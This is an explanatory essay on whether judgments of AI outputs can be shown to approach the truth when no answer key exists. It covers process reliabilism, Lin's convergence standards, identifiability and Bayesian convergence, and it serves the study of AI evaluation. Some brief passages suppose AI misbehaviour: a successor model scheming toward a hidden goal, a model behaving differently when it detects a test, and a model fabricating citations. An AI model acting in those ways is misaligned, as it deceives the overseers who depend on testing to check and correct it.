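# Can the evaluation of AI outputs be guaranteed to approach the truth without ground truth?

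## What it means to evaluate without ground truth

Evaluating an AI system usually means comparing its answers with known correct ones and reporting the share that match. This works for school mathematics and for computer code that comes with a good set of tests. But nobody has the correct answers for much of what people now ask of AI systems, such as proving an open conjecture or working out what ten conflicting studies jointly show. Researchers and companies still have to decide how far to rely on such outputs, so they use a substitute for the correct answers, often another AI model that judges each output. Do those judgments get closer to the truth as the evaluators do more work, and what must one assume to prove that they do? Statistics and computer science share this problem with epistemology, the branch of philosophy concerned with knowledge and justified belief.

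Suppose an AI system has answered 1,000 yes-or-no research questions, such as whether a compound blocks a certain receptor or whether an inequality holds in every dimension. Several AI judges mark each answer right or wrong, and one of them marks 720 right. There is no answer key, so someone has to decide how far to trust 720 as the number of correct answers.

An *output* is whatever the system produces for evaluation, which here means one of the 1,000 answers. The *evaluator*, or judge, is the person, AI model or procedure that marks an output as right or wrong, or scores it. *Ground truth* is the correct answer to a question, available independently of the evaluation under test. The system's *accuracy* is the share of its answers that match the ground truth, and a judge's accuracy is the share of its marks that are correct, including when it marks a wrong answer "wrong".

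Neither figure can be determined from the sheet. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 answers are correct. A judge that passes 650 of them and 70 of the 300 wrong ones marks 720 answers "right" and makes 120 mistakes, so it is 88 per cent accurate. A second judge that passes all 700 correct answers and 20 wrong ones also marks 720 "right", but it is 98 per cent accurate. A third that passes only 420 correct answers and all 300 wrong ones reaches the same total with 42 per cent accuracy, which is worse than tossing a coin. All three would put the system's accuracy at 72 per cent, close to the true 70, though the third would be close only by luck.

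The answer key is often a human judgement too. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes an experiment on 1,918 sentences from the responses of Google's Gemini model. High-quality human raters gave each sentence a "golden label", accurate or inaccurate, and the experimenters counted any other rating as correct if it matched that label. This is a reasonable substitute for the truth when careful people can look up the facts. But it measures agreement with a better-placed group of judges, so a rating that repeats their mistake still counts as correct.

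### Why the key is missing

An answer key can be missing because the answer lies in the future. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which AI agents research whether the next, more capable agent is safe. They end by forecasting the probability that the new agent is not *scheming*, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. People could check the forecast by deploying the agent and watching what it does, but if the forecast was wrong, they would find out through the harm the agent caused. With a forecast of next quarter's inflation, they can simply wait three months and score it. So the delay matters less than what people have to decide before the answer comes.

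In other cases, people could establish the truth today, but doing so would take too much work. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model on 372 open problems in mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42 per cent of the results came with a complete certificate in Lean, a programming language whose checker verifies every logical step of a proof. At that point nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The remaining results depend on expert readers, who typically take months or years to check major results in mathematics, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others, a rate of repair that Leech et al. call normal for frontier work. Specialists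 could in principle settle any one of the papers, but there are not enough specialists to settle them all. Some proofs are too long for anyone to check by hand. In November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in roughly 17 million lines of Lean code, which only a machine can check, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

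More time and money would not help an evaluator who cannot recognise the right answer. Bowkis and colleagues separate *crisp* research tasks, on which experts reliably agree what counts as correct, from *fuzzy* ones, which lack clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. They call a fuzzy task hard to supervise when human judgement on it is systematically flawed. Systematic flaws matter because adding more judges tends to cancel out scattered errors but not a bias that everyone shares.

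*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) gives an example from AI systems that analyse data. An agent receives gene-expression measurements and reports which type of cell expresses a given gene most strongly. An evaluator who studies a single run from beginning to end cannot establish whether the answer came from the measurements or from the model's training, because that depends on what the agent would have answered had the data been different. Finding out requires altering the data and running the agent again. The answer may well be correct either way, but the example is relevant here because the material the evaluator examines does not show what the evaluator needs to know.

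For some questions, such as whether a hospital should give its last ventilator to the younger of two patients, people dispute whether a correct answer exists. Moral realists hold that one does, and that it does not depend on what anybody thinks. Expressivists hold that moral claims express attitudes rather than describe facts, so on a simple version of their view there is no truth for the judges' marks to approach. Relativists hold that the answer depends on a community's norms, so a good survey of that community might serve as the answer key. Ethics benchmarks need labels whichever view is right. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) describes benchmarking methods in which language models annotate the test questions instead of people. A score on such a test measures how well a system matches its annotators. Calling that score accuracy assumes that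 correct answers exist and that the annotators are good at finding them, and a moral realist could accept the first assumption but reject the second.

### Testing the evaluator

One would like to test a judge before relying on it. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk he gave while leading alignment research at OpenAI, Leike (2023) said that the tasks for such a test should come from the real world, be too difficult for people to judge unaided, and have some ground truth for scoring the result. "This is the whole problem," he added, because real tasks that difficult do not come with a ground truth.

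Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 questions have known answers, and that a judge marks 95 of those 100 correctly. The 100 are the questions people were able to answer, so they are not a random sample. The 95 per cent figure applies to the other 900 only if the judge does equally well on harder questions, and checking that would require the missing answers. Bowkis and colleagues describe the same problem in training. People can train an agent on tasks they can mark, but they cannot directly measure whether the skill transfers to a task on which nobody can evaluate its performance.

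Researchers can partly make up for missing ground truth by building tests whose answers someone can check. Leike recommended planting flaws in real outputs and counting how many the evaluator finds, though he conceded when discussing his results that the flaws people insert may not be hard to find. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) likewise gives an AI evaluator samples whose correct answers the testers know. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) give non-experts a task that only experts can do reliably, then have experts score the result. They hope to gain enough justified confidence in a technique to use it without the experts. But they would then be using it on tasks that no expert could score, where this test can't show whether it works.

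Another approach is to ask which evaluation people prefer instead of which is correct. Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, built a tool that writes evaluations of AI agents. They had no ground truth for judging these evaluations, so they asked three experts whether the tool's evaluations or those from a simpler method were more useful. Across 40 cases, the experts preferred the tool's work in 79.5 per cent of comparisons. Their verdicts agreed almost perfectly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.923, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. An AI judge picked the same overall winner as the majority of the experts in 39 of the 40 cases.

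These are good results about preference, but they don't show whether the preferred evaluations mark agents correctly more often. Zhou and colleagues could check without the experts whether the evaluation code ran and returned something meaningful on the first attempt. It did for 65 per cent of agents, though such code can still give the wrong marks.

### Stability, agreement and truth

Whether marks approach the truth depends on how they compare with the facts. High agreement among careful experts is often evidence that they do, and a verdict that stays the same when the evaluation is repeated can seem like evidence too. But anyone could compute agreement and stability from the marks alone, without knowing anything about the subject, so neither is a guarantee.

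Repeated evaluation can make a verdict stable without making it true. The AI rater in *Human-AI Complementarity* reached each verdict by sampling a model 50 times, discarding samples in the wrong format and taking the majority of the rest. This makes the verdict more stable, and also more accurate if the model is more likely to be right than wrong. But suppose the model has a 60 per cent chance of rating a particular false sentence "accurate" in each independent sample. The majority of 50 samples is then wrong about 90 per cent of the time, and the majority of 500 almost always. For the same reason, *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) argues that a model checking its own work cannot detect the errors it makes consistently.

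Agreement can mislead similarly, because a model can often agree with people and still be biased by features unrelated to quality. *Automated Call for Action* (2026), which presents a screening system for environmental law enforcement, cites a finding by Zheng and colleagues that the language model GPT-4 agreed with human preferences on open-ended chat questions more than 80 per cent of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. Zheng and colleagues also found that the model's verdicts depended on the order and length of the answers.

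Agreement with a document doesn't guarantee that an output is true, any more than agreement with a person does. The screening system retrieves legal texts and writes reports from them, and one of its automatic scores, called faithfulness, measures whether a report matches the retrieved text. If the system retrieves the wrong legal condition, a report that repeats it can still count as faithful.

Disagreement between judges does not show that they are useless. Two judges who are each right 60 per cent of the time, and so do better than chance, will disagree on about 48 of every 100 answers if their mistakes are independent.

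Judges can be consistent and agree with each other while being wrong. For example, three judges mark answers to 1,000 chemistry questions by the textbook they all learned from, which is wrong on 100 of the questions. They agree on every mark and repeat it exactly on every rerun, but they are wrong about the same 100 questions each time.

Bowkis and colleagues cite the luminiferous aether as a case of experts going wrong together. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that this medium existed and that light waves travelled through it. Polling more physicists in 1880 would have strengthened the consensus. The Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 overturned it.

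*The Verification Tax* (2026) proves this point for calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. For example, a model might state complete confidence in each of its 1,000 answers. Its calibration error is 0 if all the answers are right and 1 if all are wrong. The questions, answers and stated confidence are the same in both cases, so an estimate based only on them is also the same, and it must be off by at least one half in one of the cases. The result extends to AI judges that see only questions and answers, however capable they are and however many evaluations they perform.

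The bound is this severe because the theorem assumes nothing that ties a judge's marks to the facts. A judge that has mastered arithmetic surely does carry information about sums, but its marks alone cannot confirm that it has mastered arithmetic, so we have to assume it. Assumptions about how judges' mistakes relate to one another, or about how hard questions resemble easy ones, might also connect marks to the facts. Under what assumptions does more evaluation bring verdicts closer to the truth?

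## Convergence to the truth as a standard of reliability

It isn't yet clear what such assumptions should establish about a method. It could be certain to have the right answer after 500 tests, certain to reach it eventually but with no known limit on the number of tests, or only likely to come close. Philosophers and statisticians have defined each of these possibilities exactly. Their definitions bear on the older question of when a belief, or a way of forming beliefs, is justified.

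### Reliable processes

In 1979 the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed process reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. A reliable process is one that produces mostly true beliefs. The share of true beliefs needn't be 100 per cent, but it should be well above 50, and Goldman's theory leaves the exact threshold vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) illustrates the view with Arthur, who justifiably believes two things that together imply a third. If Arthur believes the third only because he hopes it is true, his belief is unjustified, even though he had a good argument for it available, because wishful thinking is often wrong.

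For a belief that rests on other beliefs to be justified, the reasoning must lead mostly to truths when it starts from truths, and the starting beliefs must be justified too. An AI system could summarise ten medical studies flawlessly and still mislead its readers if the studies were wrong.

Reliabilism is attractive for AI because it doesn't require anyone to follow the system's reasoning. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek made this point about computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). Their view, computational reliabilism, is that people can be justified in believing the results of a computation too long or complex for anyone to survey, provided that the process behind it is reliable. They look for signs of reliability in verification and validation, robustness analysis, the history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge. These signs are informative for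 a weather simulation because its forecasts can soon be checked against the actual weather. But an AI judge that marks answers to open research questions has a record of success only on questions that people could already answer.

### Reliable over which cases?

A judge's reliability also depends on which of its marks one counts. Suppose a judge marks 97 per cent of answers correctly in school chemistry and 70 per cent in research chemistry. Its mark on a research answer about a receptor belongs to its marks in research chemistry, its marks in chemistry and all its marks, and each of these groups has a different share of correct marks. Reliabilists need to say which share determines whether a belief based on the mark is justified. Epistemologists call this the generality problem.

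Stefan Buijsman argues in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?* (2022) that AI systems make it untenable to measure reliability over every possible case. An AI system is typically reliable over a limited range of inputs but unreliable over all the inputs it could receive. For example, a program might classify clear photographs of skin lesions very well but give nonsense for cartoons, X-rays and random pixels. If all of those counted, a doctor wouldn't be justified in believing the program even about a clear photograph. Buijsman also argues that existing solutions to the generality problem don't let reliabilists avoid this problem by describing the process more narrowly. He would instead restrict the range by what the belief is about and by how similar other possible inputs are to the actual one.

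This seems right for the photograph. It is harder to apply to research questions, because they have to be similar in whatever makes the judge succeed or fail. Two questions may look alike to a chemist, yet the judge may get one right only because a close variant appeared in its training data. Finding out which questions are similar in this way would require the missing answers.

Another difficulty remains even when the range is clear. Laurence BonJour imagined a perfectly reliable clairvoyant named Norman, who has no evidence that he has this power or that anyone could. One day Norman finds himself believing that the President is in New York. Process reliabilism implies that this belief is justified, which seems wrong to many philosophers. A model that answered unsolved problems correctly 99 per cent of the time, without anyone having evidence of this, would put its users in Norman's position.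 They would have no more reason to believe it than to believe a model that was nearly always wrong.

Some reliabilists reply that people judge a belief by whether its source is on their mental list of approved processes, and that clairvoyance isn't on it. This may explain the intuition about Norman, but it doesn't help an evaluator decide whether a new AI judge belongs on the list.

### Reliability in every world the assumptions allow

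Hanti Lin, a philosopher at the University of California, Davis, makes reliability something inquirers can assess for themselves. *Frequentist Statistics as Internalist Reliabilism* (Lin, 2024) starts with how statisticians test a hypothesis. An urn contains 100 marbles, and a scientist wants to test whether at least half are red. She draws a marble, notes its colour, puts it back, stirs and draws again. She assumes that every marble has the same chance of being drawn and that the draws are independent. There are then 101 possible worlds, one for each number of red marbles from 0 to 100.

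Say she draws five times and rejects the hypothesis only if no marble is red. If exactly 50 are red, she will wrongly reject it with probability 1/32, or about 3 per cent. If more are red, the probability is lower. So without knowing how many marbles are red, she can work out that she will rarely reject the hypothesis if it is true.

Goldman's reliabilism judges a process by how it actually performs. Philosophers call such a view *externalist* because a person may have no access to that fact. Lin's version is *internalist* because it judges a method by how it would perform in each world compatible with the inquirer's background assumptions, and she can work this out from her own point of view. Lin thinks that externalist justification matters too.

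A guarantee can be sound even when the method fails. If someone has glued all the red marbles to the bottom of the urn, the scientist will never draw one, so she will reject the hypothesis every time, even if 80 marbles are red. Her calculation was correct for the worlds she considered, but those didn't include one with glued marbles.

Lin's approach changes the range problem without removing it. If an evaluator assumes that a judge does as well on open questions as on answered ones, the range contains only worlds where that is true. A colleague who doubts the assumption can point to the worlds left out, but the evaluator still needs a reason to exclude them. Lin says that how background assumptions are justified still needs to be explained, and philosophers disagree about whether inquirers must establish a method's reliability before relying on it.

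### From Peirce to formal learning theory

The idea that a method should be guaranteed to reach the truth goes back to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. In *Convergence to the Truth*, Lin (2024) retells Peirce's story of an ancient Greek who has seen the tide rise every half-day and provisionally accepts that it always will. Peirce thought the Greek was justified because his method "must eventually correct any error that it leads us into". By "must", Peirce meant a guarantee covering every world compatible with what the Greek did not doubt, so a method that merely happened to succeed would not qualify.

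Lin follows scholars who read Peirce as a realist. On this reading, what the tide will do doesn't depend on what the Greek ends up believing. Readers often take Peirce instead to define truth as whatever scientific inquiry converges to, which would make the guarantee trivial, since inquiry could not then converge to anything else.

Peirce's idea later split into two research traditions. Statisticians took up the idea of probably getting close to the truth, which Ronald Fisher popularised in 1925. Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold helped found formal learning theory in the 1960s by studying when a method can settle on exactly the right answer. Kevin Kelly extended that work to a wider range of problems in 1996, and Lin now tries to unite both traditions under one principle.

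### Kinds of convergence

An *inference method*, in Lin's sense, takes whatever evidence has come in and returns one of the competing answers, or a question mark if it suspends judgement. Convergence can then mean several things:

- *Uniform convergence*: there is a number n such that, in every world the background assumptions allow, the method would give the true answer after n or more observations.
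- *Pointwise convergence*: in every world the background assumptions allow, there is a number n such that the method would give the true answer after n or more observations.
- *Stability*: in every allowed world, once the method gives the true answer, it would never abandon that answer as observations continue.
- *Statistical consistency*: for any probability below 1 and any margin of error above zero, in every allowed world there is a sample size n such that, with n or more observations, the estimate would fall within that margin of the truth with at least that probability.

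Uniform and pointwise convergence differ only in the order of two quantifiers, the phrases "there is a number n" and "in every world". The order is ∃n ∀w for uniform convergence and ∀w ∃n for pointwise convergence. Changing the order changes the meaning. For example, every pupil in a school has a birthday, but it doesn't follow that they all have the same birthday.

If the assumptions allow only finitely many worlds, the difference disappears. Suppose there are three worlds, and a method needs 10 observations in the first, 40 in the second and 900 in the third. Then 900 observations are enough in all of them. With infinitely many worlds there may be no largest number, in which case nobody could say in advance how many observations are enough.

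*Internalist Reliabilism in Statistics and Machine Learning* (Lin, 2024) moves the same quantifier to obtain a uniform version of statistical consistency too. This version is achievable only for some problems. For example, 2,000 independent draws from an urn are enough to estimate the share of red marbles to within 5 percentage points with at least 95 per cent probability, whatever the true share. This follows from Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the chance of an error of ε or more by 1/(4nε²) for n draws. But no fixed sample size can guarantee such accuracy for the average of a bell-shaped distribution whose spread is unknown, because the spread could always be too large for that sample size.

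### The raven problem

In Lin's main example, a researcher wants to know whether all ravens are black. The researcher observes ravens one at a time and writes 1 for a black raven and 0 for any other colour. The background assumption is that either all ravens are black or the researcher would eventually see a non-black one if the observations went on for ever.

In one of the allowed worlds, the sequence is 1, 1, 1 and so on forever, and the answer is "yes". In all the others, a 0 appears somewhere, and the answer is "no". The assumption excludes only the world where a non-black raven exists but the researcher would never encounter it.

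No method converges uniformly here. Suppose a method always has the right answer after 1,000 ravens. If all ravens are black, it must output "yes" after 1,000 black ravens. If instead the first 1,000 ravens are black and the next is white, the method has the same evidence after 1,000 ravens, so it again outputs "yes", although the true answer is "no". The same argument works for any other number.

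Ordinary induction achieves pointwise convergence. Asked whether all ravens are black, it outputs "yes" until a non-black raven is observed and "no" from then on. If all ravens are black, it is right from the start. If the first non-black raven is number 5,000, it is wrong for the first 4,999 observations and right from the 5,000th on.

Ordinary induction is also stable. In the world where all ravens are black, its answer is always "yes". In the other worlds, its answer changes to "no" after the first non-black raven and never changes back. A stable method can start with a wrong answer and correct it, as ordinary induction does after raven 5,000.

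### A model that never fabricates citations

The same reasoning applies to testing whether an AI model ever fabricates a citation, meaning that it cites a scientific paper that doesn't exist. Testers check the model's citations one by one and can recognise any fabrication they see. Each real citation corresponds to a black raven. The testers also assume that the model stays the same and that, if it does fabricate citations, one would eventually turn up if testing went on forever.

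If testers check 10,000 citations and all of them are real, the model may never fabricate citations, or its first fabrication may come at citation 10,001. No fixed number of tests, however large, can rule out a later fabrication.

The testers can still use a stable method that converges pointwise, answering "it never fabricates" until they see a fabrication and "it fabricates" from then on. Under their assumptions, this method is sure to reach the right answer and keep it. But only the answer "it fabricates" is final. If the model never fabricates, the testers will be right from the first day, though they will never be able to tell.

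This guarantee depends on the assumption that if the model fabricates, testing would eventually reveal it. That might fail if the model fabricates only in Icelandic and nobody tests it in Icelandic, or if it behaves differently when it detects a test. The testers would then see the same results whether or not the model fabricates, so even unlimited evidence from these tests would not show which is true.

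Testers can set a sample size in advance if they ask instead whether the fabrication rate is below some limit, and also assume that each citation has the same chance of being fabricated, independently of the others. If that chance were 0.03 per cent, 10,000 citations in a row would all be real only about 5 per cent of the time, so a clean run of that length is fairly strong evidence that the rate is lower. But it doesn't show that fabrications never happen, since a rate just under 0.03 per cent would still mean nearly 300 in a million citations.

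### The highest achievable standard

Lin argues that when uniform convergence is impossible, testers should strive for the highest standard achievable for the problem at hand. An earlier draft of Lin's *Convergence to the Truth* makes this necessary for a method to be among the best, and the later version makes it necessary for a method to be justified at all. For ravens, the highest achievable standard of those considered so far is pointwise convergence with stability.

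The standard depends on the problem. *Unified Inductive Logic* (Lin, 2024) shows this by comparing the ravens with two questions about a coin. The first is whether the coin is fair. A fair coin could in principle land heads every time, so no finite sequence of tosses strictly rules out fairness, and the best available guarantee is a high probability of giving exactly the right answer. The second question is how likely the coin is to land heads. That chance could be any real number between 0 and 1, and there are more of those than there are possible finite records of tosses. No method can therefore give every value as an answer, and the most it can guarantee is a high probability of coming close to the true one.

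Both questions arise for AI judges, provided that someone can score their marks. Testing whether a judge is merely guessing on yes-no questions is like testing whether a coin is fair. One consistent method is to conclude that the judge is guessing whenever its share of correct marks lies within n^(−1/4) of one half, where n is the number of marks. After 10,000 marks this band runs from 40 to 60 per cent, so a judge that is right 55 per cent of the time will almost certainly still be classed as a guesser. The band excludes 55 per cent only after 160,000 marks. A narrower band would reduce the number needed, but a judge's accuracy could always be closer to 50 per cent, so no number of marks is enough for every judge.

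Researchers who estimate how accurately a machine learning model will predict new cases have also raised their standards as better guarantees became available. In 1973 Hirotugu Akaike proved, under certain assumptions, that the average of his estimator approaches the right value as data accumulate. This guarantee is weaker than consistency, because the individual estimates may stay scattered. Since 2020 several groups have proved stronger guarantees for *cross-validation*, which repeatedly trains a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest. As Lin reports, certain versions are pointwise consistent for a broad range of models, including neural networks, and their typical error halves when the amount of data quadruples. These results assume that all cases have known answers and come independently from one unchanging source.

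Lin's thesis seems right when one method offers everything another does and a stronger guarantee as well, since it is hard to see why anyone should prefer the weaker one. But methods usually differ in other ways. Suppose a quick way of estimating a judge's accuracy is always off by a tenth of a percentage point, while a consistent one needs a million more marks to come within two points. The quick estimate never converges to the truth, yet an evaluator who only needs to be within two points could reasonably choose it. The draft's wording is easier to defend against this example, since a method may fall short of the best and still be justified for a given purpose.

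Lin also leaves open which standards belong in the ranking and in what order. He notes that some standards may not be comparable, and that some problems may have several highest achievable standards or none. The principle would then need revising.

### Carnap's objection

Hans Reichenbach defended induction by its long-run results. Rudolf Carnap objected in 1945 that norms for the long run don't determine what to conclude now. A method that outputs "not all ravens are black" for its first million observations, whatever colour the ravens are, and then switches to ordinary induction still converges pointwise to the truth. So does a citation checker that tosses a coin for its first 10,000 verdicts and then switches to a convergent method. Knowing that a method will eventually be right therefore doesn't help people decide whether to rely on a verdict today.

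The reply, which grew out of Putnam's work, is to require stability as well. Stability links a method's current verdict to its possible later ones, so a long-run requirement can constrain the next verdict. Lin proves that in the raven problem, no method that is both pointwise convergent and stable ever outputs "no" when all the ravens observed so far have been black.

To prove this, suppose a method outputs "no" after seven black ravens. Since it converges, it must eventually output "yes" if every later raven is black too, perhaps after twenty. Now suppose the first twenty ravens are black and the twenty-first is white. The true answer is then "no". The method output "no" after seven ravens but had switched to "yes" by the twentieth, so it isn't stable.

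This is a real reply to Carnap, because it rules out particular verdicts today. The million-observation method fails because it returns "no" when it has seen only black ravens, and the coin-tossing checker fails too. But the reply doesn't settle when a method should start returning "yes". A method that suspends judgement until it has seen a billion black ravens also converges and is stable. Someone who needs an answer after 10,000 observations learns only that the answer shouldn't be "no".

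The reply doesn't limit the risk of error either. After 10,000 real citations, a tester using the stable method concludes that the model never fabricates, but the guarantee doesn't make this conclusion 99 per cent likely, or even 50 per cent. The assumptions allow the next citation to be fake and don't assign that possibility a probability. To quantify the risk, testers have to add assumptions, such as that citations are independent and the rate of fabrication is constant.

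Statistical problems need a different version of stability, because a random sample can always move a good estimate away from the truth. Konstantin Genin proposed in 2018 that the chance of finding the truth should never drop too much as the sample grows. Combined with convergence, this requirement favours simpler hypotheses in some tests. David Freedman had earlier combined convergence with the Bayesian rule for updating degrees of belief, and this combination limits the beliefs one may start with. Both approaches again use a long-run requirement to constrain the short run, but neither gives the chance of error after 10,000 observations.

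### Must a learner prove its own convergence?

Kim and Kang (2026) argue in *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI* that a machine learns a true probability only if it meets two conditions. Its estimate must converge to the true probability (the Truth Condition), and the machine must prove that the estimate converges (the Assurance Condition). The proof may use mathematics and the recorded data, but no general assumption about the data that the record doesn't imply.

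They say that the machine must assign a probability of exactly 1 to its estimates converging, though it may still expect early mistakes. Convergence concerns infinitely many future stages, and no machine can inspect them all, so only a proof could establish it, and a proof either exists or it doesn't. In their view, a machine that converges without such a proof is a lucky guesser. This resembles BonJour's complaint about Norman, a clairvoyant who is reliable but has no reason to think so.

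Kim and Kang reject the usual assumption that data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) when the target is a true probability. For example, whether or not it rains tomorrow, the true chance of rain could have been 30, 50 or 90 per cent, so one day's weather doesn't show whether a forecast of that chance was correct. The i.i.d. assumption solves this by treating many days as draws with a single, constant chance of rain. They argue that this is circular, because the machine would already need to know the chance on each day to know which days share the same chance.

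The objection identifies a real risk, but the reasoning isn't circular. Someone who assumes that an urn's contents stay the same between draws hasn't assumed that 70 marbles are red. They still need draws to find out whether 70 or 30 are red, and enough draws will very probably show which. The risk is that the assumption could be false, and a finite record can't prove it true.

An inquirer also probably couldn't meet the Assurance Condition in ordinary cases. Kim and Kang discuss only probabilities, but we can apply the condition to the ravens. A record of 10,000 black ravens is compatible with a world where a white raven exists but nobody would ever see it. Ordinary induction never reaches the truth in that world, so the record can't imply that it will. The inquirer has to assume that such a raven would eventually appear, which is the kind of general assumption that Kim and Kang exclude.

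Kim and Kang do give one case that meets both conditions, the probability of a sentence in a finite "ideal corpus" of everything that some group of people said or wrote up to a certain time. A machine with the whole corpus can calculate this probability exactly because the record already contains everything the answer depends on. They acknowledge that the result doesn't cover sentences that nobody has used yet, and that no real machine has the ideal corpus. Evaluators of AI outputs mostly want to know about cases outside the record.

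A weaker and more reasonable demand is that someone be able to prove convergence from openly stated assumptions. Ordinary induction meets this demand in the raven problem. Norman's clairvoyance doesn't, because he has no assumptions from which its reliability follows. The proof doesn't have to come from the learner. A thermometer can't prove that it is accurate, but the engineers who calibrate it can explain why it should be. Likewise, the people who rely on an AI judge need the proof. Even if the judge produced it, they would still have to check it and decide whether to accept its assumptions.

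## When evidence can and cannot settle the question

No method is guaranteed to reach the truth unless the true answer and its rivals would eventually produce different evidence. In the raven problem they would, because the researcher assumes that any non-black raven would be observed sooner or later. But two possible worlds can differ in the respect an evaluator cares about and still produce the same evidence forever, in which case no conclusion drawn from that evidence can be right in both.

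### Two worlds with the same verdicts

An AI system answers a long series of yes-no research questions, and a single judge passes 60 per cent of the answers. In World A, 60 per cent of the answers are right, and the judge passes exactly those. In World B, 50 per cent are right, and the judge passes 90 per cent of the right answers and 30 per cent of the wrong ones, so its pass rate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60.

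If the verdicts are independent draws, any particular record of n verdicts with k passes has probability 0.6^k × 0.4^(n−k) in both World A and World B. If an evaluator starts with a credence, or degree of belief, of 0.7 in World A, Bayes' rule gives the new odds on World A as the old odds, 0.7 to 0.3, multiplied by the ratio of the record's probabilities in the two worlds. That ratio is 1, so the credence stays at 0.7 however many verdicts the evaluator sees.

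A question is *identifiable* if different answers to it would give different probabilities to some of the records an evaluator might see. The system's accuracy is not identifiable from this judge's verdicts alone. If the system's accuracy is *a*, and the judge passes a share *s* of right answers and a share *f* of wrong ones, the pass rate is *q* = *a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × *f*. With enough verdicts, *q* can be estimated to any precision, but that leaves one equation with three unknowns. If the judge passes 60 per cent of right answers and 60 per cent of wrong ones, for example, the pass rate is 60 per cent whether the system's accuracy is 0 per cent, 100 per cent or anything in between.

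Assumptions about the judge narrow the range. An evaluator who knows that s is 0.9 and f is 0.3 can calculate a = (q − f)/(s − f) = 0.5. If the evaluator knows only that s is at least 0.9 and f is at most 0.3, then a could be anywhere from about 0.43 to 0.67. More verdicts won't shrink that interval, because it comes from uncertainty about s and f.

A small random sample of answers with known ground truth would usually be enough to tell the two worlds apart. The judge makes no mistakes in World A and misjudges 20 per cent of the answers in World B, so in World B a sample of 20 would expose at least one mistake about 99 per cent of the time. Additional judges can also help, given assumptions about how their mistakes are related.

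### What a Bayesian will come to believe

The evaluator who stayed at 0.7 illustrates a general theorem about updating by Bayes' rule, whose best-known form Paul Lévy proved in 1937. Let P stand for the evaluator's initial credences, also called the *prior*, H for a hypothesis and E₁, E₂, … for the observations. Then, with P-probability 1,

P(H | E₁, …, Eₙ) → P(H | E₁, E₂, …) as n → ∞.

Credence in H tends to the probability of H given all the evidence there will ever be. If that evidence determines whether H is true, this probability is 1 when H is true and 0 when it is false, so credence converges to the truth. For World A the probability is 0.7, so credence converges to 0.7.

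Credence settles down because Bayesians cannot expect their credences to rise or fall. Take someone who gives equal credence to a coin being fair and to its having two heads. The next toss will land heads with probability 3/4, which would raise the credence in two heads to 2/3, and tails with probability 1/4, which would lower it to 0. The average is 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, the credence they began with. If such credences swung up and down forever, a gambler could buy bets on H when they were cheap, sell them when they were expensive, and make an unlimited average profit from bets that are all fair by the Bayesian's credences. Fair bets cannot yield an average profit, so the swings must die out, except on streams of evidence that together have probability 0.

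But that probability is the evaluator's own, so the theorem gives no external guarantee that the evaluator will in fact converge, as Zaffora Blando (2024) stresses in *Pride and Probability*. Someone who is certain that a coin is fair, and so gives zero credence to its being two-headed, will still be certain after a thousand heads. Brian Skyrms used the same fact to defend the theorem. He argued that it makes little sense to ask Bayesians why they think they are not on one of the probability-zero streams, since the probability in question is their own degree of belief.

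### Belot's charge of arrogance

Gordon Belot argued in 2013 that this certainty amounts to arrogance. He had in mind hypotheses that no finite record could settle. Suppose a company retrains its model whenever testers find a fabricated citation, and the testers ask whether the fabrications will ever stop for good. Schulte and Juhl (1996), in *Epistemology, Reliable Inquiry and Topology*, describe a similarly structured question from physics: are there only finitely many kinds of elementary particle? Another particle may turn up after any number of years without a discovery, and any discovery may be the last. But the complete, endless record would settle either question, so the theorem applies and a Bayesian must be certain of converging to the truth.

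A tester's credence can fail to settle on the truth however much evidence comes in. Suppose a tester gives equal credence to two possibilities. Either the model fabricates one citation in ten, at random, forever, or it does so up to some unknown point and then stops. A long enough run of real citations raises the tester's credence in the second possibility above one half, and each new fabrication brings it back below. Now suppose the fabrications never end, but the gaps between them grow fast enough that the tester becomes confident during every gap that they have ended. Each time, another fabrication reverses that judgment, and this continues forever. The tester's prior gives the set of all such streams a probability of zero.

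Belot generalised this. He called a prior open-minded about H if, whatever the record so far, some continuation would bring credence in H to at least one half and another would bring it below one half. He proved that with any such prior, the streams on which credence fails to converge to the truth are typical in a topological sense. This sense can be explained with a game in which two players take turns extending the record by any finite stretch they like. A set of streams is typical if one player can always force the result into it. With an open-minded prior, that player only has to bring the credence to at least one half and then below it on every turn.

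Non-Bayesian methods can fail here too. For any method of telling whether the fabrications will end, there is a stream on which it doesn't converge. In this stream, the model gives real citations until the method answers "yes", then fabricates them until the method answers "no", and so on. Either the method reaches a point after which it never gives the correct answer, or it keeps changing its answer forever. So no method converges on every stream, although the complete stream always determines the answer. Identifiability is necessary for convergence in every world, but not sufficient.

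Some of Belot's critics deny that topology bears on what anyone should expect. Simon Huttegger pointed out that topology is a theory of closeness and probability is a theory of rational belief, so the two need not agree. In a standard example that supports him, someone tosses a fair coin forever, and the share of heads approaches one half with probability 1. The sequences in which this happens are topologically atypical, but nobody takes that as a reason to doubt the law of large numbers.

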